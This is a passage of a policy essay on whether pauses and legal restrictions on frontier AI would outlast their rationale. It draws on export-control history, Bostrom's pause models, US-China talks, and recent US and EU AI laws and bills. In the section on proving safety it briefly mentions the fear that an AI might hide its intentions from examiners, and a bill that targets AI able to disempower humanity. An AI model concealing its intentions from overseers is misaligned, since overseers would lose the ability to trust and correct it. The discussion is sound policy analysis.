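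European manufacturers saw an opportunity. The company now called Thales Alenia Space offered satellites that it said contained no controlled American parts, so customers could launch them cheaply on Chinese rockets. The American share of the world satellite market fell from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005, according to one widely quoted estimate, and from 83% to 50% in the decade to 2008, according to another.

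Those estimates differ partly because they count different things, and neither isolates the effect of the controls. The starting share was unusually high because American companies had built the large Iridium and Globalstar satellite networks in the late 1990s, and the telecommunications crash then cut demand. The market is also so small that, if the world orders twenty large satellites in a year, each order is five percentage points of market share.

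By 2012, the Defense and State departments accepted that most communications satellites could safely come off the list. Defense officials had come to worry that American suppliers, some of which also served the military, were losing commercial customers. Congress returned the decision to the president in January 2013. The new rules took effect in November 2014, more than fifteen years after the tightening, but the ban on sending such satellites to China remained.

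Encryption controls probably fell faster because the president could relax them alone, whereas Congress had written the satellite controls into law. A politician who proposed relaxing the satellite rules also risked blame for helping Chinese missile makers.

The European alternative relied partly on American parts. In 2013 Aeroflex, an American component maker, agreed to pay $8 million for selling parts without the required approval, some of which had ended up in the supposedly uncontrolled satellites. Thales stopped offering that line. A country that controls a hard-to-replace component can restrict foreign rivals as well as its own firms.

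Neither case is a clean test of whether competition removes an obsolete rule. American exporters bore the costs of both sets of controls and hardly anyone in the country profited from them, so the controls lacked the kind of organised beneficiaries that defended trucking licences.

### No race to clone people

Human reproductive cloning shows that gaps in international rules do not necessarily lead countries to compete to host an activity. The United States and some other countries have no national ban, and governments failed to agree on a treaty. In 2005 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. A government that wanted to host the first cloning clinic could have authorised one, but none has.

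A country would have gained little by allowing human cloning. When scientists in Shanghai announced in 2018 that they had cloned macaque monkeys, they had put 79 embryos into 21 surrogate mothers for two healthy births. Similar attempts in people would risk miscarriages, disabled children and worldwide disgust, all to serve a handful of customers. China also chose not to become a haven for editing the genes of human embryos. In 2019 it jailed He Jiankui, a scientist who had edited embryos that became babies.

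Competition between countries therefore threatens a restriction only if somebody wants what it forbids. Advanced AI could bring military power and large profits, so the restraint over cloning is a poor guide to what governments would do about AI.

### Three ways to pause AI

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) asks how long people alive today should want to wait for AI that far exceeds human abilities. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks such an AI might cure ageing. If it would raise the average remaining lifespan from 40 years to 1,400, launching it now would give people a longer expected life than never launching it, as long as the risk of extinction was below 97%. If it would raise the average only to 60 years, the risk would have to be below 33%.

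Bostrom also models waiting while researchers make the system safer. His results often favour delays of months or a few years, preferably once the system exists and researchers can test it. On these assumptions, a permanent pause would be a terrible mistake. He leaves out future generations, and somebody who also counted them could accept a much longer wait.

Bostrom then compares three kinds of pause. In one, the leading developer voluntarily uses some of its lead to take extra precautions. This pause needs no regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. If the case for caution is very strong, the competitor might agree to stop too, but the pause would end as more developers reached the same level. It may also be too short to help. He thinks it is unclear who leads now, and that any lead is a few months.

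A government moratorium can last longer, and is more likely to last too long. Bostrom thinks its origin matters. If officials adopt it as a practical measure, they may end it on practical grounds, but a mass movement against AI might make the idea of superintelligence disreputable. A government could instead allow any system that met a safety standard, which would give the restriction a built-in way to end. He considers this better in theory but doubts that anyone could write sensible standards precisely enough.

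Under a national moratorium, a government might exempt its own armed forces and push AI work into secret military programmes. An international ban with effective inspections would avoid this danger. But Bostrom thinks this ban would be the most likely to become permanent, because development could not continue in any country. He also fears that the system enforcing it might grow into a global tyranny. Loose enforcement would bring a different danger, because development would continue only in countries that refused to join or that cheated.

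### Why a body without rivals might keep waiting

One reason Bostrom gives for why people who intend to launch might keep postponing it is that people often care far more about immediate downsides than about later ones. He compares them to a swimmer who has resolved to swim but hesitates to get into the cold water.

Suppose an international council expects a launch to do 10 units of harm immediately, through danger and upheaval, and to bring 15 units of benefit a year later. The council gives all future harms and benefits half weight. Launching today is worth 7.5 − 10 = −2.5, so it waits. Launching next year is worth 7.5 − 5 = 2.5, because both figures are then halved, so the council sincerely plans to launch then. When next year comes, it repeats the calculation and waits again.

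His other reason does not require this kind of inconsistency. If the council's members are always healthy and middle-aged, each generation may prefer to wait twenty years for more safety research, and twenty years later their successors will have their own reasons to wait. Older and sicker people, who would rather take the risk soon, never get to decide.

Bostrom expects that competition among several developers will usually prevent endless delay. He worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with broad discretion over timing.

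The argument works best while some danger remains. In the example, the council would wrongly wait while the immediate cost was between 7.5 and 15, but it would launch as soon as the cost fell below 7.5, so it would not keep waiting once the danger had disappeared. This kind of impatience can prolong a restriction whose rationale has weakened. A restriction that survives after everyone agrees its rationale has lapsed would need another cause, such as an agency or an industry with an interest in keeping it.

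A long pause might also create a new reason to extend it. Bostrom points out that chips and algorithms could keep improving while developers were forbidden to train larger models. If the computation a given sum could buy doubled every two years, the same sum would buy 32 times as much after ten years. Lifting the ban could then cause a sudden jump in AI's abilities, and officials could reasonably argue that ending it had become too dangerous.

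### If only one country pauses

Leicht argues that if the United States paused alone, computing power, capital and researchers would move elsewhere, probably beyond the reach of democratic governments. The data centre bill that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposed would try to prevent this with export controls on chips. Leicht objects that supply chains can move over time and that companies could gather the chips already abroad. Even a broad treaty might fail if one country stayed out and became a haven for AI developers, since it would attract all the investment the others had turned away.

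Supporters of a pause can reply that such a haven would need chips, which are hard to make. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that sells the machines needed to print them. Leicht accepts that liberal democracies control most of this supply chain. A small country could welcome researchers within months but could not build its own chip industry for many years, if ever.

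China is a harder case because it is large enough to build that industry. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, thinks China is "probably many years behind" in chips. He was defending his own government's policy, but he also said Chinese companies were ordering few of the second-tier Nvidia chips they could still buy under licence, because they were trying to develop their own. Export controls give buyers a reason to find another supplier, as the satellite rules did. The supply chain could probably support a pause of a few years, but several decades would give rivals time to replace it.

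If the chokepoint did hold, the governments that controlled it could enforce something close to a worldwide pause without a worldwide treaty. The restriction would then face less pressure from abroad to end.

### What the United States and China agreed

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence", and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. Both governments confirmed this in similar words (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

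Bessent said on 10 November that the two governments also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September Trump was reluctant to accept new guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development.

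Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. By Bessent's account, they agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither government has explained how this would work. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on safety, but "minimum guardrails" is a vague term. The two leaders still disagreed in public. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

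The announced terms do not limit the size of the models either country may train, and they give neither country the right to inspect the other's data centres. In the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The two countries are therefore still competing, and the pressure of that competition would shorten a pause by either country alone.

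Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese developers were equally close to building dangerous systems, both countries might suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle. The inspectors would need much more access than either country has offered. Governments that had already compared their testing methods would find it easier to agree on when to stop and resume training.

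### The cost of effective coordination

The better an agreement prevents cheating, the less pressure there may be to end it. Suppose two countries agree to halt frontier AI development, and each has a 10% chance of breaking the agreement in any year. The chance that both will keep it for ten years is 0.81^10, or about 12%. Inspections and penalties that cut each country's yearly chance of breaking it to 0.5% would raise the ten-year chance to about 90%.

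Suppose the halt does last ten years and researchers have made advanced AI safe by then. If the chances of a breach stayed the same, the loosely enforced agreement would last about five more years on average, and the tightly enforced one about a hundred.

Once AI was safe, a country would have more to gain from leaving a treaty that restricted AI, and it could leave openly. Such a treaty may even be easier to end than a national law. Repealing a law requires the consent of everyone who can block the repeal, whereas a single large country can wreck a treaty by withdrawing, which the Partial Test Ban Treaty, for example, allows.

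A right to leave an AI agreement is also useful to a country that wants to win the race while AI is still dangerous. If the other members punish withdrawal to prevent this, they also deter a country that wants to leave because the danger has passed. They might not believe its evidence, especially if it had become the leader in AI. The agreement would need some way of telling these two countries apart, such as tests that every member accepted in advance.

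A fixed term would make a treaty's members decide again whether to keep it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, required its members to decide after 25 years whether to extend it, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. An AI treaty that expired unless both the United States and China renewed it would be much harder to leave in place by neglect, but either country could end the halt while the danger remained.

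## How restrictions on AI have fared so far

No treaty limits frontier AI yet, so the evidence comes from national, state and European rules. Governments have already withdrawn or postponed several of them.

| Restriction | Made by | What happened | Time in force by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting by AI developers, 2023 | US president | A new president revoked the order in January 2025 | Under 15 months |
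| "Diffusion" rule on chip exports, 2025 | US Commerce Department | The department abandoned it in May 2025 | None, for most of its terms |
| Colorado's AI law, 2024 | State legislature | Legislators first postponed it in August 2025 | None |
| EU duties for high-risk AI, 2024 | European Parliament and member governments | They postponed the duties in 2026 | None |
| Licence requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | US Commerce Department | The department withdrew it the same month | 18 days |
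| California's frontier AI law, 2025 | State legislature | New York and Illinois passed similar laws | In force since January 2026 |

The table is only weak evidence that AI restrictions are easy to undo. In Coate and Morris's model, a policy becomes hard to remove only after people have invested in it, and hardly anyone invests in a rule that has not started or has lasted 18 days. The record would look roughly the same whether restrictions become entrenched after ten years or never do.

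### Rules that one president could undo

In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies that trained models with more than 10^26 operations to tell the government about the training and share the results of their safety tests. Donald Trump revoked the order on the day he returned to office, without needing a vote in Congress. Foster's model predicts this outcome when no group has profited enough from an order to defend it. The Commerce Department had proposed regular reports from developers but never finished the rule, so few people earned a living from the requirement.

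The worry behind Biden's order returned in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities (Bullock, 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*). The White House then called for a voluntary programme to test frontier models before release. The programme is weaker than Biden's order because developers can decline to take part, but it shows that Trump's revocation of the order did not reflect general agreement that the danger had passed.

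The diffusion rule had even less time, because Biden's Commerce Department issued it in his last week in office. It would have capped the number of advanced AI chips that most countries could buy. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Nvidia, which sells most of these chips, had opposed the caps, and hardly any American company stood to gain from them. The older controls on selling chips to China survived, although the government has since loosened them in some ways and tightened them in others. Both parties still regard China as a rival, so those controls have kept their public purpose, and their survival is not a sign of entrenchment.

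The US AI Safety Institute survived the change of president in a different form. The Commerce Department had set it up in 2023 to test models, mostly by agreement with their developers. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to focus on national security and on helping American companies. Mahoney and Thelen would call this change "conversion". The change also fits Boin's findings, since the new purpose came from politicians, not the institute.

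CAISI may become harder to abolish than the original institute was. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would write CAISI into law, give it $100 million a year and put it in charge of AI auditors. Lewis's evidence suggests that a statute would help it last. But the institute is not a restriction, and it had no power to block a model's release, so we can infer little from its survival about whether such a power would last.

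### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter under the export control laws. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence before the company could give any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone that night (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). A company that serves customers over the internet presumably cannot quickly tell which of them are foreign.

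The department later let specific trusted partners use the models. In a 30 June letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required". Access to Fable 5 returned the next day. For some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, it would now fall back to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to RANE's *Anthropic to restore access to Fable 5 AI model* (2026).

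Almost every factor worked against this restriction lasting. One company bore most of the cost and had a strong reason to fight it, its customers noticed within hours, and nobody's job depended on the licences. The official who had imposed the requirement could lift it with a letter and, as with the encryption controls, without a vote in Congress.

The power Lutnick claimed may outlast his order. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an unprecedented use of export law that raised legal questions. Withdrawing the letter did not answer those questions, and a later secretary could send another. Bullock calls the episode a "de facto licensing regime" that gave the company no due process, and he wants Congress to replace such improvised orders with a statute. A statute would make the government's use of the power more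 predictable, but also make the power harder to remove.

### Colorado's delay and the frontier laws

Colorado's 2024 law covers AI that helps make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend them money. It requires developers and users of these systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The governor signed it with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. They met in August 2025, could not agree on a new text, and moved the starting date to 30 June 2026. Legislators who disagree about what a law should require can still agree to postpone it, because nobody has to give up a position or change their mind about the danger to accept a later date.

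California, New York and Illinois have regulated frontier developers more directly. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and in 2025 signed a lighter one, which requires large developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. According to Bullock, the transparency provisions in the New York and Illinois laws are nearly identical. Illinois also requires outside audits.

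The California law requires so little that companies have had little reason to attack it. Bullock gives the example of Elon Musk's company xAI, which complies by publishing a bare outline of its safety practices. The copying also protects each law a little, as in a smaller version of the Brussels effect, because a developer that has written a safety framework for New York saves almost nothing if California stops requiring one.

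Congress could remove all three laws at once, and some members have tried something broader. A large 2025 budget bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which supporters cut to five years in search of a compromise. That July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to take the ban out, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recounts. The vote shows how many senators objected to leaving AI almost unregulated, but it is weaker evidence of support for any particular state law, since the frontier laws did not exist yet.

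Obernolte and Trahan's draft was narrower. It would have overridden only state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, and only for three years, while putting federal duties in their place. If Congress did nothing when the three years ended, the states could regulate again, so inaction would favour restriction, which reverses the usual default. Bullock thinks the clause would override more state laws than its sponsors seem to intend, so he opposed the draft, though he praised its federal rules.

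### The European Union's amendment

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the most ambitious of these laws and the only one that a legislature has both loosened and tightened. It bans some practices outright, imposes detailed duties on "high-risk" uses, such as software that sorts job applications or helps to control a power grid, and sets separate duties for makers of general-purpose models, which include frontier AI. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin.

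| Part of the Act | Original start | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Eight banned practices, such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for makers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Transparency duties, such as labelling AI-generated images | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, except that systems already on sale had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks |
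| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028, with machinery now excluded |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The amendment therefore delayed the duties on hiring software by 16 months but did not delay the main duties on frontier developers. According to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, it left the list of stand-alone high-risk uses unchanged. It also gave the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees general-purpose models, a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The delays alone do not make the amendment deregulation, because it also increased the regulator's work.

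Different groups wanted different parts of the deal. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty large European companies, including Airbus, asked for a two-year pause. The European Commission proposed the amendment that November and defended it as a way to make Europe more competitive. It wanted the high-risk duties to start once technical standards were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Hyperight's *EU AI Act Update* reports that national governments preferred to fix those dates in the law and also included the new ban on sexual images in their negotiating position. The European Parliament gave its final approval by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026).

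The official reason for the delay was that standards, testing arrangements and the Commission's own guidelines were unfinished, as COBALT explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Companies cannot easily show that they meet unfinished standards. This is a good reason to postpone a duty, but it does not explain the machinery exemption, which Parliament presented as a way to avoid overlapping rules. It also does not answer critics who think the duties themselves are too heavy, such as the legal scholar Raposo (2026). In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, she calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU has mainly given itself more time.

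Timing matters in theories of entrenchment, however. If the duties had begun in August 2026, large companies would by now have paid for the tests and paperwork, and some might have started to see the rules as an obstacle to smaller rivals. But most of them have yet to spend that money and can save it by winning another delay. A delay hurts companies that prepared early, because it helps competitors that did not. If the duties start in December 2027, the behaviour of large companies over the following few years will be much better evidence about entrenchment than anything so far.

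### How the proposed restrictions would end

Congress has been slow to legislate on AI. Committees approved eleven AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The pending bills can still help show whether people who write restrictions think about ending them.

The strictest is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September. It faces long odds in a Republican Congress, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. It would do three things:

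- permanently ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could carry out a plan to disempower humanity;
- pause work on advanced AI, meaning systems trained with 10^25 operations or more;
- create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, which would write safety rules and approve advanced systems before release.

People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

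The pause would end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. According to the summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the regulator need only be "up and running" with rules and a review process. The difference could matter a great deal, since large government departments nearly always have vacancies. If full staffing were required, a president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, and Congress could do so by refusing to fund them.

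Either version makes the end of the pause depend on the department's readiness, so the pause could end while advanced AI was as dangerous as before, or continue after researchers had made it safe. Once it ended, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. That gives officials a reason to finish their rules, because the department would have more to do issuing charters than waiting to open.

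The ban on superintelligence has no comparable condition, since its sponsors intend it to be permanent. The first part of their definition covers systems based on what they can do, regardless of whether people can control them. If researchers learned to control such a system reliably, it would still be illegal until Congress changed the law. Tegmark's proposed ban, which would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence is safe and the public supports it, better fits the reason for having a ban.

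Sanders's earlier bill with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would halt the construction of AI data centres, and this halt would be harder to end than the pause. It would last until Congress passed a law that "expressly terminates the moratorium", according to the bill's text as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. A comprehensive AI safety law that did not mention data centres would therefore leave the halt in force.

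The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Obernolte introduced in July with Trahan among its cosponsors, would regulate frontier AI without banning or pausing it. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI over three years would have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. The largest developers would also face assessments by government-licensed organisations. Because smaller companies would avoid most of these costs, the law would protect incumbents from newcomers less than a licence required of every company would.

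Licensed assessors would be a new group with an interest in keeping the rules, but the bill gives them less security than most licence holders have. The government would have to revoke an assessor's licence if new technology made the assessor's methods obsolete, which guards against outdated testing methods becoming entrenched.

A new under secretary of commerce would review the thresholds for coverage at least every two years and publish the reasons for each decision. The official could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to build dangerous models with a tenth of the computation, only Congress could extend the law to cover those models. The bill guards against thresholds that stay too low, as the American limits on computer exports repeatedly did, at the risk of leaving them too high.

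The same clause could in principle end most of the regime. It requires the under secretary to set the thresholds so that they cover the developers and models that present a catastrophic risk and no others. If no model still presented such a risk, she would have to raise the thresholds until they covered nobody. No other bill described here links whom it covers so closely to its reason for regulating them. But the under secretary would also head the office that enforced the rules, so by raising the thresholds that far she would risk losing her work and being blamed for any later disaster.

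## Would restrictions on frontier AI outlast their rationale?

No official has yet had to decide whether frontier AI has become safe enough to stop regulating it. Since 2023, several critics have argued that whoever has to make that decision will keep postponing it.

### The case for expecting a restriction to last

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking developers to pause the training of giant models for six months. The economist Tyler Cowen replied in *The permanent pause?* that the letter showed no awareness of public choice. He quoted an old Washington saying that in politics there is "nothing so permanent as the temporary", and asked how long it would take to set up the regulators and auditors that the signers wanted.

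Later that year, in an online debate about pausing AI, Matthew Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose open-ended legal restrictions that delayed the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years. Legislators might write an indefinite ban from the start, extend a temporary halt, as Germany did with its oldest reactors, or set standards so strict that they amounted to a ban. His estimate includes restrictions that last because AI remains dangerous, so it does not measure the chance of entrenchment alone.

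The economist Robin Hanson objects to the word "pause" because it suggests that researchers will soon find reliable ways to control AI. He sees little reason to expect that, so a rule that stayed in force until regulators stopped expressing concern could last a long time. He also expects its scope to grow. By his estimate, the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year. At that rate, an ability that costs $100 million today would cost $100,000 in three years, and a regulator that used to watch five companies might have to watch thousands. No clear line separates AI from other software, so he fears the agency could end up regulating most software.

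Together with the theories in earlier sections, these worries suggest the following argument:

1. The restriction gives an agency or official the power to decide when it ends.
2. Some groups gain from it for reasons other than safety.
3. Those groups organise before its rationale lapses.
4. The people who would gain from repeal are weaker.
5. Veto points or inattention protect the rule.
6. No foreign rival forces the government to reconsider.

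If all six premises are true, the restriction will probably outlast its rationale, but it could also do so if some are false. Premises 2 to 4 involve organised beneficiaries, for example, but the ban on supersonic flight lasted for decades with hardly any.

### Officials who can end it

Premise 1 is true of most of the proposed regimes, and officials who fear blame will be slow to declare a danger over. But an official who can act alone is often faster than a legislature. Presidents raised the limit on computer exports nearly a thousandfold while Congress failed to repeal the law behind it. The Commerce Department withdrew its licence requirement for Fable 5 after 18 days.

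What happens if the official does nothing matters more. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits on frontier* (2026) describes a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. That delay would end automatically. Amodei also suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases, and a block with no time limit would last until somebody lifted it.

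### Groups that gain for other reasons

Premise 2 is almost certainly true. Matthew Barnett expected people who feared for their jobs or preferred the status quo to take over a pause that safety campaigners had started. The present coalition already includes many such people. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a 2026 forum post, records a conversation with an Anima Labs contributor who goes by antra. Antra predicts that "all the rent-seekers" will join too.

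A ban that voters kept to protect jobs would have a second public purpose, so only the rent-seekers' support would point to entrenchment.

Premise 3 depends on how long the danger lasts. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a worldwide halt that would continue until the field had "justified confidence" that it could proceed without risking catastrophe, and warns that this might take decades of research. In twenty years, chip inspectors could build whole careers, and investors could build businesses around whatever AI remained legal. A 90-day delay would be too short for either. Unfortunately, restrictions against a danger that lasts for decades are the most worth having, but they also give their beneficiaries the most time to organise.

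### Who would want repeal?

Premise 4 is the most doubtful premise about interest groups. Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's value at almost $1 trillion in June. If lifting a restriction were worth $10 billion a year to each of five developers, any one of them could pay for a national campaign alone and still come out ahead. In Olson's terms, the developers are the small group with large stakes. In *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, the security expert Bruce Schneier attributes the push to block state AI laws to "conservative ideology, cash, and China". A campaign to repeal restrictions on frontier AI could draw on all three.

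The AI industry is rich but divided. Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause when Fortune reported the company's value. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support work on tools for slowing automated AI development. These people want restraint while AI is dangerous, and may well want the restrictions repealed once it is safe. But David Sacks, a White House adviser, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture.

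A restriction could also make its opponents poorer. Much of a frontier developer's value comes from the better models that investors expect it to build. After ten years of a ban, that value would be gone, and many of the developer's researchers would have found other work. The lobby for repeal would therefore be strongest in the early years, when the danger was least likely to have passed.

Opponents of a long pause also expect it to deprive people of large benefits, including cures for diseases and much higher incomes, but losses that large do not guarantee repeal. In *Pause For Thought*, a survey of the 2023 debate, Scott Alexander points out that California has in effect banned building houses, which people a century ago would have thought impossible without a police state. Californians can see the effect on house prices, but homeowners who object to new houses vote where the houses would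 go, while many of the people who would live in them vote somewhere else. By contrast, the beneficiaries of advanced AI would mostly vote in the same national elections as its opponents.

Those beneficiaries may not know what they are missing, since nobody can name the drugs that an unbuilt AI would have discovered. A repeal campaign would also get little help from public opinion. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes an October 2026 survey in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Respondents might answer differently if everyone agreed that AI was safe.

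### Gridlock, neglect and foreign rivals

Premise 5 is plausible in the United States because Congress passes few laws. Winter and Bullock count only 27 bills that became law in 2023. They use this figure to argue against a broad federal block on state AI laws, because Congress would be unlikely to reverse it. The same argument applies equally to a federal restriction on frontier AI.

The AI researcher Nora Belrose predicted in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that lifting a pause would become a culture-war issue with almost no connection to the state of safety research. If so, a restriction could survive because one party had made it a cause. It could also end if the other party won the next election, as Lewis found that agencies often did after a change of party. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January (Parekh, *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*,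 2026), but Trump can still veto their bills. Any AI statute passed in the next two years will almost certainly need support from both parties, which will make it harder to pass and probably harder to repeal.

Neglect is less likely than gridlock to keep restrictions in place, at least at first, because few subjects get more attention than AI. But a successful ban would mean no new frontier models, and so less news about them. The referendum measures Freitas-Groff studied lasted largely because people stopped thinking about them.

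Premise 6 probably fails within a few years for a country that acts alone. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. A pause might slow this progress, since researchers need computers for their experiments. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition of countries could hold back dangerous AI for at least a few years, but doubts it could do so for decades.

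Antra expects any ban on training new models to last three or four years before somebody defects, but also calls lifting one "virtually impossible". Both could be true if governments kept the law but lost control of the technology. Matthew Barnett similarly argued that a pause of more than a few decades would probably require a global police state, because any country that defected could become immensely rich. He compared this to tax havens, which survive although most governments would like to eliminate them. If he is right, a very long ban is less likely, but it would also be more alarming because of the enforcement it would probably require.

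### Who could show that the danger has passed?

The six premises assume that people will know when the rationale has lapsed, but with AI they may never agree on whether it has. Matthew Barnett thought a temporary halt would be extended by default because nobody knows how to prove a new system safe. The main fear is that an AI might hide its intentions even from people examining it closely. He doubted that developers could meet a standard of proof within decades, or perhaps even centuries, without a breakthrough in understanding how these systems work internally.

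Supporters of a pause have not settled what standard must be met before work can resume. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) accepts that a pause will be credible only if its terms set out when it begins, when it ends and who decides. Jungpil Hahn, in *Anthropic's call for AI development pause deserves attention*, objects that the company answers none of these questions. He asks how well researchers would have to understand AI systems before work could resume, and who would check.

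Carlsmith thinks a demand for formal proof could lead governments astray, because waiting has risks too. He puts the average person's chance of dying at 0.75% a year, and the chance of an existential catastrophe from a cause other than AI, such as an engineered pandemic, at 0.1% a year. If safe superintelligence would remove these risks, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from AI by more than people lose by waiting.

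Suppose launching an advanced system today would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe, and each year of research cuts that risk by a fifth. The launch date then depends heavily on the standard:

| Launch when | Years of waiting | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Another year would cut the risk by less than 0.75 points | 8 | 3.4% |
| Another year would cut the risk by less than 0.1 points | 17 | 0.45% |
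| The risk is below 0.01%, which is close to proof | 35 | 0.008% |

Someone who cared only about people alive now might choose the first standard, while someone who cared mainly about future generations might choose the second. They could agree on every fact and still disagree for nine years about whether the restriction had served its purpose. If the law required something close to proof, the restriction would continue for 18 years after both wanted to end it.

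The restriction might also prevent people from gathering the evidence that would justify lifting it. Hanson points out that people mostly learn to control things by observing them and trying to control them, which they cannot do with systems that nobody may build. Regulators could reduce this problem by allowing safety research on existing models, or on slightly stronger ones in secure laboratories, but the results might not apply to much more capable systems.

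A developer can show evidence of safety to its national regulator in confidence. Carlsmith doubts that an American company could do the same with an international body, because some of the staff might pass the company's methods to China. The company might therefore have evidence of safety that it can't show to the people whose approval it needs.

David Manheim, who argued for a moratorium in the 2023 debate, was "very much not convinced" that a policy everyone agreed was irrelevant would last indefinitely. This comes close to denying that a pause would become entrenched. But he was mostly persuaded that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade. If people never agree that the danger has passed, a pause can last a very long time without being entrenched, and people who would have benefited from AI will lose as much as they would under an entrenched pause.

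### Which mistake is worse?

Defenders of restraint can accept that a restriction might last too long and still want it, because extinction, unlike a bad law, is permanent. Suppose a restriction would lower the risk of AI wiping out humanity from 10% to 5%, but has a 30% chance of lasting thirty years too long. At Carlsmith's rate of 0.1% a year, thirty extra years would carry about a 3% risk of some other catastrophe that AI might have prevented. A 30% chance of those extra years therefore adds about 0.9 percentage points of risk, much less than the 5 points the restriction removes. But if the restriction lowered the risk from AI by only half a point, it would add more risk than it removed.

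This calculation leaves out the people who would die of ordinary causes while they waited, which is Bostrom's main concern about permanent bans. It also depends on the world being fairly safe without advanced AI. Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, but he thought that without AI, humanity had a more than 50% chance of dying out or falling into severe decline within a century. On those figures, a permanent ban would be more dangerous than AI, although he thought short, well-designed pauses could help a lot.

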